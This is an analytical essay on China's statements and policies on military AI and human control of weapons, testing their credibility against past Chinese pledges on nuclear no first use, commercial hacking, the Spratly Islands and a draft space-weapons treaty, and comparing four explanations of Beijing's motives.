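The procurement requests show what parts of the PLA wanted, not what it has put into service. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA published them partly to attract companies that had not worked for it before, so the requests probably overrepresent commercial software and leave out the most secret programmes. In some requests, the word for "target" may mean only an object for a camera to detect. The documents have gone offline, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual ones because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check the findings.

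There is even less evidence of what the PLA has fielded. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US commission that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI, an assessment that is now nearly three years old. Restraint could explain the lack of such weapons, but technical difficulty is at least as good an explanation. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts set out obstacles to developing and deploying military AI.

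Secrecy can lead outsiders to underestimate or overestimate China's military AI. Kania thinks the real programmes very likely go well beyond what is public, but a government may also show off equipment that barely works in order to worry its rivals.

### Rules and weapons reviews

An army can show how it understands human control by publishing the rules for its officers. The United States has published far more such rules than China has.

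| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09, public since 2012 | No known parallel (Kania, 2020) |
| Ban on developing them | None in the directive | No public law or measure (Bode and colleagues, 2023) |
| Ethics of military AI | Published principles and guidelines | No public PLA policy (Metcalf, 2022) |
| Testing | Public standards and guidance | No public policy (Kania, 2020) |

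The Chinese column relies on research from 2020 to 2023, but the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper did not fill the gaps. The PLA may well have internal rules. Metcalf writes that its current doctrine does not accept an operator giving up control of a weapon to AI, which would be a stricter rule than the American one if the PLA enforced it. But foreigners can't read such a rule, so they can't rely on it, and the PLA could change it without telling anyone.

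The American directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, but it requires a review process for them and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bode and colleagues describe "appropriate" as an elastic standard that helps Washington influence the international debate without binding its own weapons programmes. Publishing the directive makes the United States more transparent than China, though not necessarily more restrained, because a journalist or a senator can ask whether a given weapon went through the review.

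Chinese officials can write detailed rules on AI. Bode and colleagues list several sets of principles and standards for civilian AI, and CNA summarised guidance on ethics in science and technology that the Party and the government jointly published in March 2022. It is uncertain whether any of this restrains the PLA, but the civilian rules suggest that the lack of published military rules reflects secrecy, or a wish to keep options open, more than inexperience.

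Weapons reviews are a more awkward subject for China because it raised them itself, complaining in 2016 that they differ from state to state. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. China is a party to that protocol and the United States is not, although it reviews weapons under its own policy. China's complaint is a fair argument for a treaty, but it also gives states a reason to explain how their own reviews work. China could describe the steps and say who can reject a weapon without revealing anything about a particular design.

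### Does the PLA want to talk?

In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published in May 2022, Allen disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI, and that the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. Allen had previously directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. During the same period, China's diplomats were calling for international dialogue. Allen argued that these calls were earning China a good reputation without the burdens of taking part.

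Allen's account is among the best evidence for positioning, because he was directly involved and the PLA could easily have agreed to talks, which would not have required it to give up any weapons. But Allen gives only the American side. The PLA may have feared that discussing testing would expose how far behind it was, or it may not have wanted to reward Washington with military talks while the two disagreed about other things.

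His broader claim that China's military does not want to talk about AI now needs qualifying. In May 2024, Americans and Chinese held unofficial, closed-door talks in Thailand. Retired general Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop (2024) that he wanted unofficial dialogues to inform official ones on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments promised an agreement on military crisis communication.

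The clearest change came on 6 December 2026, when the PLA Air Force made arguments that usually come from China's diplomats. It held a seminar in Zhuhai on unmanned intelligent technologies, with representatives from over 30 countries. The participants discussed "security governance", and a Chinese air force official called for more communication about policy and coordination on rules, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026).

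The seminar's setting weakens it as evidence of restraint. It was held the day before China's largest air show opened in the same city, and it included a showcase of unmanned products and advice on building them cheaply. Some of the guests may have been potential customers. Xinhua reported no proposal to limit any weapon and did not name the countries, so its report doesn't show whether any American officers attended. The PLA will evidently discuss AI with foreign forces when it is the host and sets the agenda. But Allen wanted the two armed forces most likely to fight each other to compare how they prevent accidents, and the seminar is still some way from that.

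### One plan, or several agencies?

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) argue in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* that China's position on autonomous weapons is ambivalent because people in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy work in competing ways, and each kind of work produces its own idea of how much human control is appropriate. If they are right, a gap between what China's diplomats say and what the PLA builds could arise without anyone in Beijing planning it.

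China's approach to military AI will look inconsistent from abroad even if everyone involved does their job honestly, because their jobs give them different aims. An engineer might see a drone that needs less help from its operator as progress. A manufacturer can charge more for that drone and has little reason to lobby for a ban. An officer wants it to act quickly but still follow commands, and a diplomat needs wording on human control that other delegations will accept.

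The disagreements in PLA publications support this account. A major general has asked for automated decisions, while the armed forces' newspaper insists that commanders are irreplaceable, and a single plan would probably not produce both positions. The account also explains why Chinese diplomats could invite dialogue while the PLA refused it. If Qiao-Franco and Bode are right, the people who wrote the diplomats' statements have little say over the weapons. A mismatch between the statements and the weapons is then weaker evidence of deceit than it seems, but the statements are also weaker evidence of restraint.

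Confusion between agencies explains the mismatch less well the longer it lasts. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson call the ambiguity strategic, though it could have started as confusion and survived because it was useful. China has kept the same narrow definition of a banned weapon since 2018, while its drones have improved enormously. The agencies all answer to Xi, who could order the PLA to adopt the diplomats' standard. In the July 2026 remarks that Varma quotes, he asked the PLA for more unmanned technology and combat capability but did not mention human control.

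## Have China's earlier security pledges held?

China's pledges on military AI are too recent to show whether they will hold under pressure, so analysts look at older ones. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has lasted six decades. A 2015 understanding on commercial hacking seems to have held only partly, and for a few years at most. Xi Jinping's remark that year about the Spratly Islands was a poor guide to what followed. The treaty on space weapons that China drafted with Russia never took effect, but it shows what China offers when it writes rules for weapons it is building.

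### No first use

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Beijing has rarely announced policy through formal government statements, which gave this one unusual authority, according to a book excerpt in ThePrint, an Indian news site.

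The pledge has no conditions, and a violation would be obvious. But nobody could verify it in advance, so foreign observers looked for evidence in China's forces. China traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have slowed any surprise attack. It also kept few warheads. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 in 2019, most on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. In the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, China stopped building up its force and producing material for more bombs. It could have continued, so this comes close to restraint in the strict sense.

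China's no-first-use pledge was also easy to keep. A first strike with such a small arsenal would have invited China's own destruction, and keeping warheads in depots suits the Communist Party, which worries about officers acting without orders. No other country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 either, so China's record is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. The pledge would be hardest to keep in a war that China was losing.

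Zhang reports that China now has an estimated 620 warheads and has built about 320 missile silos since 2020. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also says China is working towards "early warning counterstrike", meaning that it would fire back before the enemy's missiles landed. In December 2024 China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

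The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, suggests that Beijing may be moving beyond no first use. It cites a reported US intelligence finding that China secretly carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. If that finding is right, it would contradict the claim by China's State Council Information Office that China has always honoured a separate pledge, its moratorium on nuclear testing.

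Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, looked for five signs that China might be abandoning its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Two had appeared. Some warheads were probably on missiles, and some units were practising high alert. Cheng found no exercises that rehearsed a first strike, no removal of the pledge from official statements and no growth in Chinese calls to drop it. Most warheads still seem to be in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 warheads, or roughly one in twenty, are on missiles.

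Some Chinese writers have wanted more flexibility than the no-first-use pledge allows. A 2004 PLA textbook lists conventional attacks on nuclear plants and major cities among the occasions for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", which appears to mean threatening nuclear use, though it also reaffirms the pledge. Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, has called for a review of the pledge, according to the South China Morning Post. Cheng thinks China still follows no first use in its doctrine and operations, but might abandon it if the regime's survival were at stake.

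Zhang argues that the buildup serves an old strategy. Chinese leaders always wanted to be able to strike back, and American missile defences and precise weapons have made that harder. This explanation fits the evidence better than the theory that China has dropped its pledge, since a force meant to survive an American attack would need more missiles and faster reactions. But with faster reactions, China could fire because of a false alarm, and so use nuclear weapons first while believing that it had kept its word. The 1964 wording does not address this danger.

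A second Chinese promise has done less to limit the arsenal. In June 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesperson repeated that China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). That wording could fit 290 warheads or 620, because China decides what its security requires. China still gains from both promises. Baev (2026) observes that China finds it convenient to present itself as a force for nuclear restraint while Russia makes nuclear threats.

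### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

At a White House news conference with Xi Jinping on 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Xi said nearly the same thing minutes later, according to the Obama administration's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

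The understanding did not cover ordinary spying. AFCEA's *United States and China Reach Cyber Espionage Agreement* reported that the White House limited it to theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage. A Chinese hacker who stole fighter jet plans for the PLA would arguably not have broken it, but one who passed a solar company's trade secrets to a Chinese competitor would have.

Xi had reason to agree. In 2014 the United States had indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* reports that nine days before the announcement, Obama called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop". The press was also reporting that the United States was preparing sanctions, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* concluded that the threat seemed to have worked. After reaching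 the understanding, Obama still asked, "are words followed by actions?" and kept sanctions available.

The security company FireEye could partly answer this question because it investigated break-ins for its customers. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The company counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

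The decline in those figures began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents announced the understanding, so the understanding did not start it. FireEye suggested several causes, including American indictments, public exposure of the hackers, and Xi's efforts to centralise military hacking and stop officials from using state resources for their own ends. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the announcement, and Lawfare noted that the victims included semiconductor firms. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warned that the hackers might simply have become stealthier.

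In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of its anti-hacking agreement with the United States. He added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was "not black and white", according to The Himalayan Times' *US accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement* (2018). Others doubted that there was proof of a breach. When Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication, asked the State Department about a US trade investigation into Chinese hacking, the department cited no specific violation.

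The Council on Foreign Relations offered the cynical explanation that commercial hacking returned because Beijing had only ever intended to stop getting caught. That is possible, and it would mean that American detection had changed China's behavior, though by less than Obama wanted. Most likely, pressure reduced the hacking, and the understanding gave Xi a dignified way to accept a change that had already begun. By late 2018 the two countries were fighting a tariff war, and China had less goodwill to protect.

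### What Xi said about the Spratly Islands

At the same press conference, Xi discussed the Spratlys, which China calls the Nansha Islands. Several countries claim these reefs in the South China Sea, and China was building runways on some of them. Xi said the construction did not "target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization".

This was much looser than the understanding on hacking. Obama had just said he was worried about militarisation, but announced no agreement on it. Xi described an intention, which can change, and did not define "militarization". The headline of Xinhua's official English report, *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), sounds more like a promise than Xi's remark does.

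Americans understood Xi's statement as a pledge to keep weapons off the islands. Chinese officials could point to his remarks shortly before, that the islands had been Chinese "since ancient times" and that China had the right to uphold its sovereignty there. On that view, guarding them is ordinary defence. The following month, the Foreign Ministry's Hua Chunying said there was "no such thing" as China militarising the islands (Tiezzi, 2015), which did little to clarify which equipment would count as militarisation.

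Within a year of China's pledge not to militarise the disputed islands, new photographs raised doubts about it, according to The New York Times' *New Photos Cast Doubt on China’s Vow Not to Militarize Disputed Islands*. The US State Department later accused China of putting anti-ship cruise missiles on the outposts and expanding military radar there (VOVWORLD's *US criticizes China for breaking promises in East Sea*). The department has a stake in the dispute, but if its account of the missiles is right, China militarised the islands by any ordinary definition.

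It is harder to establish whether Xi lied. He may have meant only that China would not build bases for attacking its neighbours, or he may have changed his mind. Either way, foreign governments that planned around the remark would have been badly prepared. Overhead images of the islands did little to settle the argument, because it moved from what China had built to what "militarisation" meant.

### The draft treaty on weapons in space

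China and Russia submitted their draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, on 12 February 2008. *China and Russia jointly submitted the draft Treaty on PPWT* (2008), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the aim was to prevent an arms race in space. Thirteen months earlier, the PLA had destroyed one of China's own satellites with a ground-launched missile.

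The revised version, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014), has two central rules. States would promise "not to place any weapons in outer space" and not to use or threaten force against the space objects of other members. The definitions determine how much this would restrict:

- A weapon counts as "placed" in space if it circles the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or is permanently stationed in space. A missile that flies up from the ground, hits a satellite and never enters orbit would not count.
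- "Force" means deliberately damaging an object that belongs to another state. Destroying one's own satellite would not count either.

China could have repeated its 2007 anti-satellite missile test without breaking the treaty it was proposing. It could also have built as many of these missiles as it liked, provided it never fired them at another member's satellite or threatened to.

The draft failed to win wide support mainly because it omitted these missiles and ground-based lasers, according to The Space Review. The United States made a similar complaint about a related Russian-led proposal, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Rejects Russia-Led UN Proposal to Limit Militarization of Space*. The draft also left verification to a possible later protocol. It would have taken effect only after all five permanent members of the Security Council ratified it, so China would not have been bound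 unless the United States was too.

In a presentation defending the draft treaty, Liu argued that it bans behaviour rather than hardware, and that treaties can work without verification, as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty does. A ban on attacking satellites would have been useful, because China built its missile to do that. The United States was hardly more restrained. Two days after China and Russia presented the draft, it revealed a plan to shoot down a failing satellite of its own. Krepon, in *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*, found neither the treaty nor the American explanation for the plan credible.

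China broke no pledge, because the treaty never came into force, but the case is useful for judging its other proposals. The treaty would have banned weapons in orbit, where China feared American plans, but left China's own ground-launched missiles in service. China's proposals on autonomous weapons follow a similar pattern. In 2018 it wanted to ban only their use, and the five characteristics it uses to define them exclude nearly everything that armies are building.

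### Which pledges shaped conduct?

| Case | Precise? | Built into China's forces? | Could a rival detect a breach? | Costly for China to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first use | Yes | Yes, though less than before | Preparations perhaps, the act certainly | Not very, while its arsenal was small |
| Commercial hacking | Fairly | No | Often, on the victims' computers | Yes, in lost trade secrets |
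| Spratly remark | No | No | Yes, from photographs | Yes, in lost military bases |
| Space treaty, if adopted | Yes, but narrow | No | Sometimes; no agreed inspections | Not very in peacetime |

Precise wording seems to have been necessary for China's pledges to hold, but not sufficient. It helped the understanding on hacking because American companies could find the intruders and Washington was ready to punish them. The no-first-use pledge had no such enforcement, but China organised its nuclear forces around it, so breaking it would have taken preparation as well as a decision.

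According to the last column, the pledge that has lasted longest ruled out little that China wanted to do, while those that required it to forgo trade secrets or island bases held less well. A good record may therefore partly mean that a government chose promises that were easy to keep.

The Lima affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is the AI statement that most resembles China's no-first-use pledge. It is fairly clear and suits China anyway, so it will probably last too. But outsiders have no visible evidence of compliance comparable to warheads stored in a depot, apart from their missiles.

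The 2021 position paper is more like the Spratly remark. "Absolute military advantage" is as open to argument as "militarization", and China could defend almost any weapon as being under "human control". The request that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is more precise, but no foreign government can check whether China's weapons meet it. FireEye could study Chinese hacking because the evidence was on its customers' machines. Foreign engineers might be able to examine a Chinese drone after an army bought or captured one, but that could be too late.

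### The trouble with four cases

These cases are well known partly because people argue about them, so they aren't a random sample of China's pledges. Even a random sample of four would tell us little. If a government kept half its pledges, there would still be a 31% chance that it had kept at most one of the four sampled.

China may have kept its less publicized pledges better. The State Council Information Office says that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian factories. These figures are China's own, and being inspected does not prove compliance. But the inspections show that China can accept intrusive checks under a binding treaty that also applies to its rivals. None of its proposals on military AI includes anything comparable.

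Other great powers also have mixed records. Russia abandoned its no-first-use pledge in 1993, as Cheng notes. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *PAROS Treaty*, US Space Command accused Russia of testing a weapon in orbit in July 2020, although Russia had co-written the draft treaty that would have banned such weapons. The United States withdrew from two major missile treaties, one on defences against long-range missiles and one on intermediate-range missiles, and China complains about both withdrawals in its white paper. Withdrawing openly is different from cheating because a rival knows that the limits no longer apply. But a Chinese planner deciding whether to give up a useful weapon would still have to consider that the next American president might leave the agreement.

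## How do analysts read the statements as a whole?

Analysts mostly agree on what China has said about military AI but disagree about why it has said it. Some think Chinese leaders genuinely worry about accidents and machines that escape control. Others see the statements as a bid for influence, a way to keep China's options open, or what any great power would do. Many hold more than one of these views, since a government can worry about the risks and seek an advantage at the same time. The explanations are still worth separating because they lead to different expectations about what China will do next.

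### Real concern about accidents and loss of control

Chinese leaders could want a very strong army and still worry about military AI. A false alarm could start a nuclear war that destroyed China, and the Communist Party would fear a weapon that acted without orders.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) argues that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligent AI, so it has a stake in China being willing to engage. The paper quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping warned that AI could escape human control and called for early-warning and emergency response systems. Xi's warning carries more weight than a diplomat's, but he was talking about AI in general, not military AI specifically. Because MIRI set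 out to collect encouraging statements, its collection can't show how typical they are.

Some Chinese scholars have raised the same worry about weapons. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run Track II (unofficial) talks among experts, including some former officials. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* proposed a way for the two countries to rank the possible causes of a military crisis involving AI. Three other participants published replies alongside it.

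One analyst, Xiao Qian, described the two countries as caught in a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. In this view, China's military build-up and its appeals for restraint could both come from fear of the United States. Xiao called the Lima affirmation a "valuable precedent" because it showed that national security concerns need not prevent the two governments from agreeing on a matter of survival.

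Sun Chenghao, another Chinese participant, wanted a person to approve or supervise nuclear command and the identification of targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems run without constant human control. He warned that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems is only "formal approval or symbolic oversight", and said governments must be able to demonstrate real control. His position is much stricter than China's official criteria, which would allow a munition that picks its own targets and cannot be recalled.

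Xiao and Sun Chenghao are scholars writing partly for American readers, so their views are weak evidence of what the Central Military Commission thinks. But their views show that people in Chinese policy circles can publicly support tighter limits than their government has proposed.

Sincere fear doesn't always lead to restraint. Stokes reported that Chinese experts worry about American forces using AI to find China's nuclear weapons, which could leave China unable to retaliate. He thought this worry might be one of several reasons China is expanding its arsenal.

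If concern about military AI is China's main motive, it should be most willing to take practical steps that prevent accidents, including those that bring little publicity. Sun Chenghao suggested announcing deployments in advance, reporting on operations afterwards and rehearsing crises together. The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed to open in September 2026 fits this prediction, but the PLA's earlier refusals to discuss AI with the Pentagon do not.

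### Positioning

Many analysts emphasise what China gains from making these statements. Pardhi made this argument about the 2021 paper, and others have since extended it to China's wider diplomacy. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes how China has presented itself as a provider of public goods in AI governance and gained ground in developing countries while the United States remained wary of multilateral forums. The article also predicts commercial benefits for China, because the spread of Chinese regulatory standards would hurt American companies in global markets.

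Foreign Policy in Focus' *China's Arms Control White Paper Reconfigures Global Security Governance* interprets the November 2025 white paper as a plan to shape the rules for AI, cyberspace and outer space. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* connects the growing list of subjects with a change in how Beijing has presented itself in arms control since 1995. Both arguments can be true even if China believes in its proposals, because a country can be sincere and still want to write the rules.

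A more critical reading is that China's promises don't restrict the weapons it finds useful. Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Dossier*, examined the Lima affirmation a few weeks after the meeting. Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, wrote that its promises "ring hollow" because they mainly concern strategic nuclear strikes and leave open what AI may do in conventional war. He added that decisions on strategic strikes already rely heavily on AI to identify targets, but cited no evidence for this. Both objections apply equally to Biden, who made the same promises.

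Kania recalled in Lawfare that Beijing had repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism" and called for cooperation in cyberspace while the PLA kept developing its own offensive cyber capabilities. She asked whether China would use the talks on autonomous weapons in the same way.

If this view is right, we would expect China to speak most generously where the audience is large and the promise requires little of it, the PLA to carry on as before, and China to sign popular non-binding texts. China has often done the first two but not the third, which supporters of this view find hard to explain. They can reply that China wins over developing countries mainly with training and technology, so refusing to sign a few texts on weapons does little to weaken their support.

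### Keeping options open

China does not know whether it will be ahead or behind in military AI in ten years. If it falls behind, it will want rules that hold back the United States, but the same rules would hold back the PLA if China takes the lead. So for now, it makes sense for China to keep proposing a treaty while avoiding firm commitments.

Kania wrote in 2018 that China had an "apparent preference for optionality", and Stokes told a US commission in 2024 that China's ambiguous policy left it free to field autonomous weapons if the technology matured. Stokes also thought Chinese leaders might be undecided. Commanders may distrust AI because they can't see how it reaches its conclusions, while the Party may come to trust programmable machines more than people. Leaders torn between these views would want to put off the decision.

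In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) considered China unlikely to propose any regulation that would restrict military AI, because it was quickly adding AI to its own forces. They noted that China had not defined the "responsible way" to develop the technology. China had already proposed banning some autonomous weapons, but under its criteria the ban would have covered almost nothing that armies were building.

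Su and Yuan, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also translated a Chinese analysis of how AI might be combined with nuclear weapons. It lists better intelligence, better command systems, and launchers with more autonomy to strike as possibilities, not as Chinese plans. Still, Chinese experts were writing about more autonomous nuclear launchers before Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

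More recently, Sulima Samujłło's *Framing AI at the UN* (2026) studied what China said about AI at the United Nations in 2024 and 2025. Its main finding is that China deliberately uses "normative ambiguity", meaning principles broad enough to suit very different political systems. This ambiguity limits outside scrutiny and leaves room for different policies at home. Mako, and Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, also think China benefits from loose definitions.

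If China is hedging, it should abstain more often than it votes no, and attach conditions without dates. Its position should also become firmer once it can tell whom the rules would help. For example, if the PLA gained a clear lead, Chinese diplomats should become less interested in a treaty. An early promise to give up a weapon that the PLA wanted would be strong evidence against hedging.

### Ordinary great-power behaviour

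Much of China's conduct looks less unusual when compared with that of other military powers. Su and Yuan compare China with the United States and Russia, which also want to lead in AI and use it to win future wars. They add that China followed other countries, including the United States, in calling for a way to hold people accountable for military AI.

The Geneva conference of November 2026 illustrates how widespread the reluctance is. The Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia blamed the weak result on opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound by a new law. Most of these countries are American allies, and few analysts would see their reluctance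 as a sign of aggressive plans.

Critics of China also have to consider what other armed forces already do. The same summary reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, though Bot Mutiny could not verify the figure. Analysts can compare what the PLA writes and buys with American practice, but not how it would use AI in combat, because it has not fought a war for decades.

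This explanation is weaker where China behaves differently from other powers. Løvold notes that the United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines on autonomous weapons, while China says it supports a binding treaty under certain conditions. China also publishes less about its rules than the United States does. If China were simply behaving like a great power, we would expect it to sign when the United States signs. It signed in The Hague in 2023 but not in Seoul a year later.

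### Comparing the explanations with the record

The ratings in the table are judgements of how well each explanation fits the main events, and supporters of each explanation would dispute some of them.

| Event | Concern | Positioning | Hedge | Great-power behaviour | Does it help us choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 position paper | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | No |
| 2022 criteria for a ban | Partial fit | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | A little, against concern |
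| 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Partial fit | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | A little, against concern |
| Not joining the US declaration, 2023 | Partial fit | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | A little, against concern |
| Not endorsing the Seoul text, 2024 | Partial fit | Partial fit | Good fit | Poor fit | Yes, against great-power behaviour |
| Lima affirmation, 2024 | Good fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Good fit | A little, against a hedge |
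| Abstention on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Partial fit | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Yes, for a hedge |
| Not endorsing the A Coruña text, 2026 | Partial fit | Partial fit | Good fit | Good fit | A little, for a hedge or great-power behaviour |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | No |
| Geneva conference, November 2026 | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | No |

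China's abstention in 2025 is the most informative event. Like its abstention a year later, it is hard to explain by a desire for good publicity. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, so China wasn't simply copying them. A government that wanted to stay free to take either side later would likely abstain.

The Lima affirmation is the main evidence against reading China's statements as a hedge, because Xi gave up an option in writing, though it may not have been an option China wanted.

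The two events of November 2026 received a lot of attention but are weak evidence either way. In Shenzhen, Xi publicly called for human control of AI without mentioning weapons. He might have done so for any of the four reasons. In Geneva, China reportedly expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. But the same sentence in Bot Mutiny says the same of "European and NATO states" in general, and the next section of the summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law. Some governments evidently sounded willing without wanting to be bound, and China may have been one of them. Løvold reports that delegates did at least some of the final bargaining behind closed doors, so outsiders can't easily check.

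A simple calculation shows why the abstention is worth more than the 2021 paper. Suppose an observer thinks each of the four explanations has a 25% chance of being China's main motive. If China would have published the paper with a probability of 90% in every case, the paper changes nothing. Now suppose that China would abstain with a probability of 70% if it were hedging, 40% if it were concerned or acting as an ordinary great power, and 20% if it were positioning itself. The chance that it is hedging then becomes:

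0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20) ≈ 0.41

The chance that positioning is the main motive falls to about 12%. These numbers are only illustrative, and several refusals may reflect a single decision to avoid outside commitments on weapons.

The hedging interpretation also has an unfair advantage in the table, because almost anything vague or noncommittal fits it, making it hard to disprove. It would be more convincing if its supporters predicted what China would do once it had less reason to wait. They had one such chance in September 2026, when states agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. China accepted the definition but still abstained the following month on a call for negotiations.

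Qiao-Franco and Bode argue that several agencies shape China's position. If so, different explanations may be true of different officials, and it would be a mistake to look for a single motive.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who took part in the exchange with Sisson, proposed steps that would reveal more than most of the events in the table. He suggested that both countries promise to require human approval before any weapon is used in peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts another aircraft. He also suggested that they notify each other of drone-swarm exercises and share principles for testing military AI.

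A worried government should welcome these measures and want to work out the details. One that mainly wanted credit might announce the promise and then avoid follow-up meetings. A hedging government would probably accept the notifications before accepting a rule about weapons, and an ordinary great power would insist that the United States do exactly the same. Kahl called such measures "no-regrets" because they could reduce the risk of accidents even if the two governments never trusted each other.

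### Mistaking a refusal for aggressive intent

A government's refusal to sign a text, even a harmless one, does not show that it has aggressive plans. Most of the states at the A Coruña summit did not sign there, and the ten that joined later presumably did so for reasons other than giving up such plans.

Votes against a text can be just as misleading. Britain and France voted against the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, but that does not mean they want AI to launch their nuclear weapons.

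Kahl thinks that even a sincere government could be reluctant to accept firm limits on military AI, because verifying them is difficult and would require openness that might expose its weaknesses or help foreign spies. This concern is a better reason to refuse inspections than to decline to sign a voluntary declaration, as China did.

People also tend to make this mistake only about their rivals. Jin Liang of the *Beijing Daily*, whose article Geopolitechs summarised, treated China's refusal in A Coruña as a matter of sovereignty but America's as a bid for dominance. American writers can easily do the reverse. If each side takes the other's refusal as proof of hostility, both have more reason to arm, which is the security dilemma that Xiao described.

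A refusal still shows that a government didn't want others to hold it to the text, and several refusals in a row suggest that the wording was not the only problem. But a government might want that freedom in order to attack, deter an attack, keep its weaknesses secret or avoid criticism.

### Mistaking a costless sentence for restraint

The opposite mistake, treating agreement as proof that a government has given something up, often begins with a loose summary. In Lima, the two presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Within weeks, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, described this as an agreement "barring the use of AI for nuclear command and control". Such a ban would also cover early warning, planning and communications, which the presidents did not mention, though Triolo added that the exact nature of the agreement and any means of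 enforcing it were unclear.

The same thing happened after Shenzhen. AsiaOne's headline accurately reported Scott Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. A week later, Udinmwen ran the headline "Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI", which changed "involve" to "in charge" and dropped the attribution to Bessent. China had still not published any such agreement.

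Counting statements doesn't help much either. MIRI shows that Chinese leaders have talked about cooperation for years, which is useful for an American official deciding whether to propose talks, but it does not show that the PLA has given up any weapon.

Although the Lima affirmation required no concessions, negotiators can use it as a starting point without believing that it has already changed anyone's plans. Kahl wants to build on it with a promise that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. That would be a more demanding promise, because an army might well want to disrupt those systems in a war.

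Trusting these statements too much could be dangerous in a crisis. Wortzel warned that China signals human control over nuclear weapons while PLA writers push for more autonomy in conventional combat, so an adversary might misjudge where humans are in charge. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone to fire on an American ship, an American commander who thought Xi had promised human involvement in every military decision would be more likely to conclude that a Chinese officer had ordered the attack.
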